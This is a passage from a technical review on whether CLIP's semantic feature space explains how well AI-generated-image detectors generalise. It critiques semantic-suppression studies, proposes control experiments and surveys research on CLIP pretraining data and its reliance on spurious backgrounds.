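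| Dataset | Frozen CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (training) | 0.333 | 0.317 | −0.016 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.385 | 0.398 | +0.013 |
| DFDC | 0.392 | 0.413 | +0.021 |

These figures are good evidence that fine-tuning leaves identity structure in place, but weaker evidence that the structure becomes more dominant on unfamiliar data. The changes are 3–5% of the frozen values, and there are no repeated runs to show how much they vary. The gap was already larger on the two unfamiliar datasets before tuning. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data appears only in the last of the five layers measured. In layers 8 and 12, the gap fell on all three datasets, and in layer 4 it rose on all three.

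Shuai and colleagues then estimated a semantic subspace from the mean feature of each person in the training set and calculated what share of each image's squared feature length lay inside it. They call this share semantic occupancy. On all three datasets, misclassified images had higher average occupancy than correctly classified ones.

A weak forgery trace would produce this pattern even if the semantic component were harmless. Suppose every image has a semantic component of length 3, perpendicular to its trace. Occupancy is then 9/18, or 50%, for an image whose trace also has length 3, and 9/10, or 90%, for an image whose trace has length 1. The weaker trace makes the second image harder to classify and also raises its occupancy.

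The third piece of evidence is an intervention, so it should count for more than the first two. Shuai and colleagues shrank the semantic component of frozen CLIP features by various amounts and trained a linear probe on the resulting features. The table gives the probe's detection performance in per cent.

| Removal strength $\lambda$ | FaceForensics++ (training) | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
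| 0 (baseline) | 84.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.2 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

On the unfamiliar datasets, all eight results with some removal are above the baseline, by 0.1 to 1.4 points and by about 0.8 on average. But performance does not rise steadily with $\lambda$, and results on the training dataset vary by 1.1 points with no trend. The eight comparisons also share only two baseline runs, so a slightly unlucky baseline on each dataset could account for the pattern. If the effect is real, it is small. The largest $\lambda$ tested was 0.8, so the probe could still recover the content, and it trained for only two epochs. The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing how quickly the probe learns content, not the effect of removing content completely.

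Shuai and colleagues also derive an optimal strength. They assume that the error on a new domain is approximately

$$R(\lambda) \approx R_0 + (1-\lambda)^2\,\Gamma_{\text{sem}} + \lambda^2\,\Gamma_{\text{cost}}$$

Here $\Gamma_{\text{sem}}$ is the harm from keeping content, and $\Gamma_{\text{cost}}$ is the harm from deleting useful evidence that overlaps with it or from estimating the subspace wrongly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

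$$\lambda^* = \frac{\Gamma_{\text{sem}}}{\Gamma_{\text{sem}}+\Gamma_{\text{cost}}}$$

If the harm is 3 and the penalty is 1, the best amount to remove is 75% of the semantic component. The formula explains why moderate removal might work best, but it isn't evidence that content is harmful, because making $\Gamma_{\text{sem}}$ positive already assumes harm. If content did no harm, $\lambda^*$ would be zero. The paper does not estimate the harm or the penalty from data.

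### Geometric Semantic Decoupling

GSD, the detector built on this analysis, runs two copies of CLIP. One stays frozen and supplies the semantic directions, and the other is trained for detection. In each of the last four layers, GSD finds these directions by applying SVD to the frozen copy's patch vectors, then subtracts part of the component along them from the trainable copy's features. The subtraction is stronger for images with higher occupancy, and its strength also differs between layers. Using GSD in the first four layers instead hurt performance substantially, which Shuai and colleagues attribute to the fine detail that early layers carry.

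On five sets of manipulated faces, GSD raised the mean AUC of fine-tuned CLIP from 88.8% to 94.4%. It also added 3.9 points to BLIP and nearly 5 to SigLIP, two other encoders trained with captions. These gains are much larger than those in the linear-probe experiment, but the ablations give reason to doubt that they come from suppressing content.

The strength of suppression has little effect on accuracy. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.05, which leaves 95% of the targeted component in place, mean accuracy on five face datasets was 83.0%. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 it was 83.9%, and with the adaptive version it was 84.2%. The comparison has no run with $\lambda = 0$, so it doesn't measure the effect of the module itself.

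The number of directions suppressed matters just as little. Suppressing a single direction gave a mean AUC of 91.4%, compared with 91.7% for 64 directions. One direction cannot distinguish many different people. GSD, as described, does not subtract the mean before applying SVD, so its first direction may largely be the average patch vector, which all images share. Skipping this step might also explain why Shuai and colleagues find that the first few components hold nearly all the variance of CLIP's face features, whereas Zhiyuan Yan and his co-authors needed 160 components to reach 90% in the Effort study.

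### One pattern, two explanations

Chu and colleagues attribute their detector's generalisation to the content clusters that survive in their t-SNE plots, whereas Shuai and colleagues think surviving clusters are why detectors fail. The two groups also report different effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which breaks up the clusters in Chu and colleagues' plots but leaves them intact in Shuai and colleagues' plots.

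Differences in training could explain this. Chu and colleagues tuned CLIP with LoRA on Stable Diffusion images, while Shuai and colleagues updated the whole encoder on faces or ProGAN images. Shuai's group trained GSD with a learning rate of only one millionth, and if their baseline used the same rate, its features may have stayed close to the original ones. Whatever the reason, content clusters accompany success in one study and failure in the other, so finding them in a detector is not enough to explain either outcome.

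*Semantic Discrepancy-aware Detector for Image Forgery Identification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a third position, that semantic concepts should guide detectors instead of being suppressed. Its detector, SDD, learns to reconstruct the features of real images only, using CLIP patch vectors sampled from real photographs. Its reconstructions should therefore be worse for generated images, and a second network uses the differences between the features and their reconstructions to look for possible traces of generation.

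Wang and colleagues base their argument partly on a comparison of features across categories. In CNNSpot, a convolutional detector, the difference between real and generated images was consistent from one category to another, but in CLIP it was not. They infer that different concepts may lead a detector to use different traces. This is a problem for the semantic-regulariser claim, which requires the direction from real to generated to be roughly the same for all kinds of content. CLIP generalises better than CNNSpot even though its direction is apparently less consistent.

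The accounts are partly compatible, because Effort protects the encoder's weights, and so its ability to compute its features, while GSD weakens the semantic content in the features that the final classifier uses. An encoder might need to represent walls and skies to detect that a texture is wrong, even though a classifier that uses "wall" or "sky" directly will be misled by them. Preserving the early computation and removing semantic content near the output would then both help, which fits GSD's failure in the first four layers and its success in the last four.

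The distinction between using content as context and using it as evidence fits the results better than the simpler explanation that semantics help while frozen and do harm once training alters them. Deleting caption directions seemed to help the 2023 detector, even though its encoder was frozen throughout. Freezing the encoder does not stop a detector from using content as evidence.

One could test this version by deleting the semantic directions from a trained Effort detector's final features and retraining only the classifier. Accuracy on unfamiliar scenes should rise if the classifier uses content only as evidence of whether an image is real or fake, and fall if it needs content to interpret the other features.

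### What benchmark scores leave open

Detectors with opposite designs get similar scores. The table gives mean accuracy on the 19 test sets for detectors trained on ProGAN images.

| Detector | Treatment of content | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with a linear layer | Leaves it unchanged | 81.4% |
| SDD | Uses it as a guide | 93.6% |
| Effort | Protects the dominant weights | 95.2% |
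| GSD | Suppresses it | 97.3% |

GSD's lead over Effort is weak evidence that suppressing the semantic directions works better than preserving them, because more than half of that lead comes from one set of images, made by a guided diffusion model. On that set, Effort's accuracy is 69.2% and GSD's is 91.9%. Effort's average precision there is 95.4%, so it mostly ranks the images correctly but puts the threshold in the wrong place.

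Baseline scores also vary more than the effects being tested. Fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 60.6% on these 19 sets in the 2023 study and 86.2% in the Effort study. Shuai and colleagues list a CLIP baseline at 74.6%. A gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on how well someone tuned the baseline. The methods also differ in preprocessing, augmentation and training time, any of which might produce a two-point lead.

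Some of the gains may also depend on biased data. Light JPEG compression at quality 95 lowers NS-Net's accuracy from 93.2% to 85.6% on AIGCDetectBenchmark, and from 87.0% to 68.9% on AIGIBench. Both losses are larger than the corresponding gains from deleting semantic directions in the full detector. On AIGIBench's social media images, NS-Net detects 18.4% of the generated ones and the 2023 detector detects 55.5%, but the 2023 detector also mislabels about twice as many real images as NS-Net does.

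### Controls for a removal experiment

Deleting any part of a feature vector can change accuracy, so a removal experiment needs a control that deletes something non-semantic, most obviously the same number of random directions. Neither Shuai and colleagues nor NS-Net reports this control. It would show, for example, whether GSD's gain requires removing semantic directions or whether any disturbance of the last four layers would produce it.

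Deleting random directions usually removes too little variance to be a good control. Ten random directions out of 768 hold 1.3% of the variance on average, whereas ten semantic ones might hold 40%. Matching that 40% would take about 307 random directions, so the control would no longer delete the same number of directions. A closer match is to subtract the mean feature of each content group and delete ten directions along which the remaining differences have a large spread. These directions describe how images of the same thing vary, so deleting them removes a comparable amount of information but less of the content.

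Researchers also need to check what they deleted. A new classifier trained on the remaining features should recognise content no better than chance. If the detector is nonlinear, this should also hold for a nonlinear classifier. A second classifier, trained only on the deleted part, should fail to separate real from generated images. If it succeeds, the experiment has also removed traces of generation.

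The detector's classifier should then train again on the altered features. Without retraining, accuracy could fall just because the old weights no longer fit.

### How much of a gain to attribute

Suppose that a CLIP detector averages 85% on unfamiliar generators and a network trained end to end on the same images averages 70%, so the gain to explain is 15 points. All numbers in this example are invented. Each row of the table shows the average of several runs in which the classifier is retrained after deleting ten directions or none. The content test has ten categories, so chance is 10%.

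| Deleted directions | Share of variance | Content recognised | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% | 85% |
| Random | 1% | 92% | 85% |
| Non-semantic, matched for variance | 40% | 90% | 82% |
| Semantic | 40% | 12% | 79% |

Deleting the semantic directions lowers performance by 6 points. Deleting equally influential non-semantic directions lowers it by 3, so only the other 3 points are specific to semantic content. Comparing only with random directions would have doubled this estimate to 6. The semantic subspace therefore accounts for 3 of the 15 points gained, or a fifth, and something else must explain the remaining 12.

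The other checks show how far to trust this figure. If content recognition had dropped only to 60%, much of the semantic structure would have survived, and three points could underestimate its contribution. If the deleted directions alone detected generated images with 65% accuracy, part of the three points would come from deleting traces of generation. If each average over repeated runs is uncertain by 0.5 points, the difference between two averages is uncertain by about 0.7. Three points would then be a clear result, but the 0.46 points that Chu and colleagues gained by freezing deep blocks would not.

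Deleting the semantic directions could also raise accuracy. If accuracy rose to 88% after the deletion and fell to 82% in the matched control, content would be lowering the detector's accuracy by six points relative to the control. That would be much stronger evidence for semantic fallback than the linear-probe results. Repeating the comparison with AUC would show whether the change came from better separation or from a shift in the scores.

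## Changing the pretraining data and the supervision

The most direct way to find out what makes CLIP generalise is to retrain it with different images or captions. This is expensive, and all the detection studies above started from encoders that someone else had pretrained. Researchers in object recognition have retrained smaller versions of CLIP since 2022, and their results mostly indicate that the generalisation comes from the pretraining images, not the captions.

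### Measuring robustness

A model that recognises photographs well usually recognises sketches better too, so a high score on sketches does not show that a model is unusually robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, correct for this by measuring effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

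Here $\beta$ gives the accuracy expected on the shifted test set of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy as $f$. For example, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet therefore has an effective robustness of about 6 points on ImageNetV2.

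The other common test sets also use ImageNet's categories. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

### Captions or images

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once with CLIP's loss and the captions, and once as an ordinary classifier with ImageNet's labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two models followed the same trend, and neither came close to the original CLIP's effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

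These models were weak. With the best captions, the CLIP version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The experiment might therefore have missed a small benefit, though it could have detected one as large as the original CLIP's.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. Fang and colleagues took an encoder pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two distorted versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the images with their full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

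Fang and colleagues also tested CLIP's prompts and its contrastive loss, and found that neither explained its robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so dataset size alone can't explain it either. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by allowing training on images nobody has labelled.

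The YFCC result is evidence against a special role for language, but organised content could still play a role, since the classifier learned from category names.

### Removing near-duplicates

The variety of the pretraining data could have helped CLIP learn general features, or it could just mean that CLIP had already seen images like those in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second possibility on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. It found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% on those with near-duplicates there.

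They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP vectors, a training image $x$ had to go if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

Suppose a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest ImageNet photograph. Every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that is then deleted, which should remove most sketches of violins.

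For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. CLIP retrained without them scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. We would expect an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy to score about 14%, so CLIP kept about 31 of its 36 points of effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the filter removed individual images, so it took out sketches of violins but left sketches of many other things. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not determine whether it combined that knowledge with what it learned from photographs of violins.

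### Removing every sketch and painting

In the follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole rendition style from the training data, including sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They estimate that 8–14% of LAION's images are renditions. The earlier study's dataset, which excluded near-duplicates of six test sets, was still at least 6.4% renditions.

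The new filter produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. A separate CLIP ViT-B/32 model was trained from scratch on LAION-Natural, on LAION-Natural with 13 million of its images replaced by renditions, and on a random LAION sample of the same size. The table gives each model's average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

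| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% |

All three models recognise photographs about equally well, but the one trained only on natural images is little more than half as accurate on renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed misfiled images from the test sets, that model's accuracy on renditions fell to 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on the random sample. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. They conclude that CLIP trained without renditions generalises to them about as well as ImageNet-trained models do.

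The filter used to build LAION-Natural was set to be right 98% of the time, so the dataset may contain up to about a million images that are not natural. A model trained on a perfectly clean version might do even worse on renditions.

This result is hard to reconcile with a semantic space that is inherently stable across domains. The natural-only model was trained with the same loss and the same kind of caption supervision, and it organised photographs well enough to recognise them as accurately as the other models did, but that organisation largely failed to extend to sketches. If CLIP's usual representation of content is stable between photographs and sketches, much of that stability comes from training on both.

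The natural-only model still had the same effective robustness as the other LAION-trained models on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs. Training on more natural images also greatly reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Controlled mixtures of styles

Filtering LAION shows that a style has to appear in the training data, but it doesn't show whether every object has to appear in that style. To find out, Kempf and colleagues trained small CLIP models on their own mixtures of ImageNet photographs with Flickr captions and images from DomainNet. DomainNet shows 345 categories as photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

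They tested the same 15 categories in each style, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, and the model had to choose among all 345 categories. Domain generalisation means recognising the tested categories in a style absent from training. Compositional generalisation means recognising them in a style that the model has seen only with other categories, such as a sketched lion after training on photographed lions and sketched violins. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

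| Training images besides photographs | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| The four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| The test style, without the 15 categories | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| The four other styles and the test style, without the 15 categories | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
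| As above, with the 15 categories added | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Seeing other styles helps a lot with clipart and sketches but not at all with paintings, which already resemble photographs. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, the largest gains on sketches came from clipart and paintings. Even the most varied mixture stays well below the last row, where the model has seen the test categories in the test style. The researchers had to add all the available examples to close this gap completely.

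The third row is more surprising because adding clipart of 330 other categories made CLIP slightly worse at recognising clipart of the 15 test categories. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model whose training sketches all show one of 330 categories can learn a shortcut, namely that sketches never show anything else. They replaced these sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 categories, so that none of the objects could be a wrong answer in the test. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9% in the varied mixture.

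An ordinary classifier trained on the same kinds of mixtures gained 7.9 points from the same change, while CLIP gained 8.8. Caption supervision evidently did not protect CLIP from this shortcut, even during pretraining, when its semantic space was forming.

Captions did seem to help in other ways. When the varied mixture left out the 15 categories in the test style, CLIP outscored the classifier by 28.1% to 22.2% on sketches and by 34.6% to 28.6% on paintings. When the mixture left out the test style altogether, the classifier was more accurate on four of the five styles, for example by 30.8% to 27.4% on clipart. The advantage of language in these experiments depends partly on the measure. Kempf and colleagues still describe CLIP as generally more robust because they compare effective robustness, which allows for differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

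### Shared features

Kempf and colleagues then looked for changes inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of 4,096. For each category, they measured how much the most important features overlapped between two styles, such as photographed and sketched lions. Training on the four other styles raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches, compared with training on photographs alone.

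The models that shared more features between styles also generalised better, as the shared-representation part of the claim predicts. This is better evidence than a plot because Kempf and colleagues measured the overlap. It does not show that sharing causes generalisation, since the change in training data could have improved both.

### Aligned embeddings that did not help

Kempf and colleagues used CLIP's failure on Quickdraw images, which are crude doodles, to test causation. The model recognised 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen in doodle form, so it could interpret doodles to some extent. Its accuracy on the other 15 categories was 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

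CLIP embedded doodles apart from images in every other style, and Kempf and colleagues thought the captions might be responsible. Half the captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", so CLIP could lower its loss by placing doodles near the word "doodle" instead of near other pictures of dogs. They retrained the model with captions that never named the style, such as "an image of a dog". Doodles now lay much closer to the other styles, but accuracy on the 15 categories fell from 1.7% to 0.7%, and accuracy on familiar categories fell to 46.2%.

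This experiment tests the semantic-regulariser claim directly because it changed how the space was arranged without changing the images or the architecture. If a more consistent arrangement across domains were enough to produce generalisation, accuracy should have risen. The other studies in this section changed the training images, the loss or the kind of supervision, any of which could affect generalisation other than through the arrangement of the space.

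The result does not show that alignment is useless. If doodled lions had moved close to the text vector for "lion", the model would have recognised them. The lions evidently did not move there, so the doodles had moved towards the other styles as a group, or only in the familiar categories. Two domains can overlap in a plot while their individual categories remain mismatched.

The same caution applies even more to the content clusters that Chu and colleagues plotted, because in detection a trained classifier produces the answer from the embeddings.

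The experiment covers only one style, and the model had barely generalised to that style to begin with. Removing style words from the captions also removed information that might have been useful. A similar intervention on sketches, where CLIP generalises moderately well, would be more informative.

### Circuits

Kempf and colleagues next tested whether the model processed doodles differently in the layers before the final embedding. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two sets of vectors match in their pattern of similarities between categories. In the intermediate layers, doodles matched the other styles less well than those styles matched each other.

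They also compared circuits, the sets of connected neurons that contribute most to a particular answer. To find a circuit, they estimated how much setting each neuron's activation to zero would change the score for a category. They kept the most influential 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. This gave one graph per category and style. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between graphs from different styles was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the rest.

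Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires shared intermediate features and circuits, and that aligned final embeddings are not enough. Their similarity measurements partly support this. Infographics, the style with the next lowest accuracy, also had the next lowest circuit similarity, at 0.246. But paintings, which the model recognised best, had a similarity of 0.266, below clipart at 0.281. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not alter the circuits to see whether accuracy changed.

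If the explanation is right, it also complicates Chu and colleagues' account, which places the stabilising effect in CLIP's deep layers. With doodles, the model still failed even though the representations near the output became more consistent across styles, while the computation leading up to them remained separate.

### Language embeddings as a bottleneck

Two studies from 2026 make a stronger case for language. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) first compared what image and text vectors contain. They took photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from the PACS dataset, generated captions that described both content and style, and measured how much information the vectors carried about category and style. Vectors from three image encoders, including CLIP's, carried substantial information about style, while text vectors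 carried almost none, even though the captions described it.

Their method therefore ignores CLIP's image encoder and uses only its text vectors to guide a new image encoder. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its category and $Z$ for the features the encoder learns. The objective is to minimise

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X \mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards features that reveal the category. The second penalises anything else the features reveal about the image once the category is known, such as whether it is a sketch. This is the information bottleneck. In practice, training pulls each image's features towards a fixed CLIP text vector for "a photo of a [class]" and keeps features of the same category close together.

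Lyou and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard domain generalisation tests with several kinds of backbone. They also found that encoders trained to match image vectors were more sensitive to small changes in unfamiliar images than encoders trained to match text vectors.

This is evidence that text vectors are useful targets, but it is less clear that they help because of their meaning. The vector for "lion" is the same in every domain because it depends only on the label, and an arbitrary fixed vector for each category would be just as stable. Language adds an arrangement of the categories, with lions nearer to tigers than to saxophones. Training with fixed random vectors in place of the text vectors would show how much that arrangement contributes.

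The measurements also count against the claim in one respect, because CLIP's image vectors for a single category changed noticeably between styles. Lyou and colleagues value the stability of the text encoder, which CLIP-based detectors usually discard.

### Language guidance in supervised training

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, add language to ordinary classifiers, without captioned images. Their explicit method compares images in pairs. If $S_v$ is the matrix of similarities between the image features in a batch of $N$ images and $S_l$ is the matrix of similarities between descriptions of their categories, training adds the penalty

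$$\frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

so that categories with similar descriptions get similar features. Their implicit method has no such penalty. It passes the image features through a frozen block from a language model on their way to the classifier.

The baseline in each comparison is the same kind of network trained without language. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The networks tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A were trained on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in its training images waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. In the skewed version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network learns to classify gender from images of mostly blonde women and non-blonde men.

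| Test | No language | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Blonde women | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

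Language helped in every row. The largest gain, for non-blonde women, is 26 points, which Gowda and colleagues report as a 94% increase relative to the baseline. The gap between blonde and non-blonde women shrank from 64 points to 43 with the implicit method, so language clearly weakened the shortcut on this dataset.

The bird results are less encouraging. With the implicit method, accuracy rose by about 8 points for waterbirds on land and about 10 for waterbirds on water, so the gap stayed at around 65 points. The network became better at recognising waterbirds without becoming less dependent on the background. For landbirds, the gap narrowed by only 4 to 5 points. Similarly, the explicit method's gain on ImageNet-R came with a gain of nearly seven points on TinyImageNet itself, and a network that is better on familiar images should do somewhat better on unfamiliar ones.

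As with the bottleneck, both methods need a control to test whether meaning is responsible for any improvement. The implicit method adds new trainable layers as well as a frozen block, so a fair control would replace the frozen block with one of the same size with random weights. For the explicit method, the control would keep the penalty but shuffle the descriptions among the categories.

### Backgrounds

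Testing whether CLIP itself uses shortcuts is a more direct way to find out whether its semantic space prevents them. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that most existing tests overstate CLIP's robustness, because researchers chose the images to expose the shortcuts of ImageNet-trained models. Their own dataset, CounterAnimal, uses unedited photographs from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animals, with one group of photographs showing typical backgrounds and another showing unusual ones, such as grass for polar bears.

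CLIP models with different backbones and pretraining data lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet-trained models were much less affected. Larger models and better pretraining data reduced the problem. Qizhou Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective does not make models more robust to such cues.

The comparison with ImageNet-trained models needs some caution. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes CounterAnimal as designed to challenge CLIP, so it may be unfavourable to CLIP for the same reason that older tests were favourable. The paper also argues that the drop cannot come from backgrounds alone. In unedited photographs, an animal in an unusual place might also be smaller, further away or partly hidden.

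Tests with artificial backgrounds avoid that problem, and CLIP uses the background there too. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), the original CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had not been trained on this dataset, so it learned the association in pretraining. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), when the choice was between spider and crab, CLIP correctly classified only 42% of spiders photographed against a beach, which is worse than guessing.

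Newer benchmarks make the test stricter. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 kinds of objects on the same set of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert, so that no object has a typical setting. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals from CounterAnimal and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal always has its own background. The test includes photographs with the backgrounds swapped. This design resembles the detection problem most closely, because the classifier can identify every animal in its training data from the background alone.

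### The same space with a different boundary

A result in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) is the closest to a test of whether CLIP's space constrains a classifier. The study sorted images by how strongly they showed common spurious cues for their category, then measured effective robustness when those cues were missing. Replacing CLIP's text-based classification with a linear layer trained on ImageNet, while keeping the image encoder frozen, significantly reduced effective robustness.

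The image vectors were identical, so the difference came from where the boundary lay. The text vectors of the category names set CLIP's usual boundary, while the linear layer learned its boundary from labelled photographs and apparently learned shortcuts from them too. *From What to How* (2025) similarly found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, although CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names such as "crane" and with images containing text.

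If the feature space prevented shortcuts by itself, the trained layer should have avoided them. A detector built on frozen CLIP also learns its boundary from labelled images, so it may learn shortcuts too. This doesn't prove that such detectors rely on content, but it removes one reason to assume that they don't.

### From recognising objects to detecting generated images

The retraining studies provide the most evidence on the claim that CLIP represents content in the same way across domains. They support a qualified version, in which the consistency depends on the styles in the pretraining data. The evidence on backgrounds and trained linear layers mostly counts against the claim that the space constrains a boundary. Only the experiment with doodle captions comes close to testing the causal claim.

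None of this settles the question for detection, where an encoder must distinguish a photograph of a lion from a generated image of one. If training gave both images the same vector, the encoder would recognise the lion equally well in each, but a detector using those vectors could not tell the images apart. The second term of Lyou and colleagues' bottleneck illustrates this conflict because it penalises everything that the category does not explain, which would include any trace of a generator. CLIP does not remove style from its image vectors, which is a weakness for their purpose but may be one reason it works for detection.

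The retraining studies also removed sketches and paintings, whereas GenImage's domains are generators whose images mostly imitate photographs. Adding paintings to the pretraining data might not help a detector transfer from Stable Diffusion to BigGAN. A wider range of photographs might help more, but none of these studies tested how that range affects detection.

The retrained models could still be useful for testing detectors. Training a linear detector on the LAION-Natural encoder and another on the encoder trained with the random LAION sample would show whether pretraining on more styles helps, since the architecture, loss and number of images are the same. Kempf and colleagues' two models, trained with different captions, would allow a more precise comparison because they were trained on the same images but arrange them differently. If the better-aligned encoder produced the better detector,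 that would be the first evidence from pretraining that the arrangement itself matters for detection.
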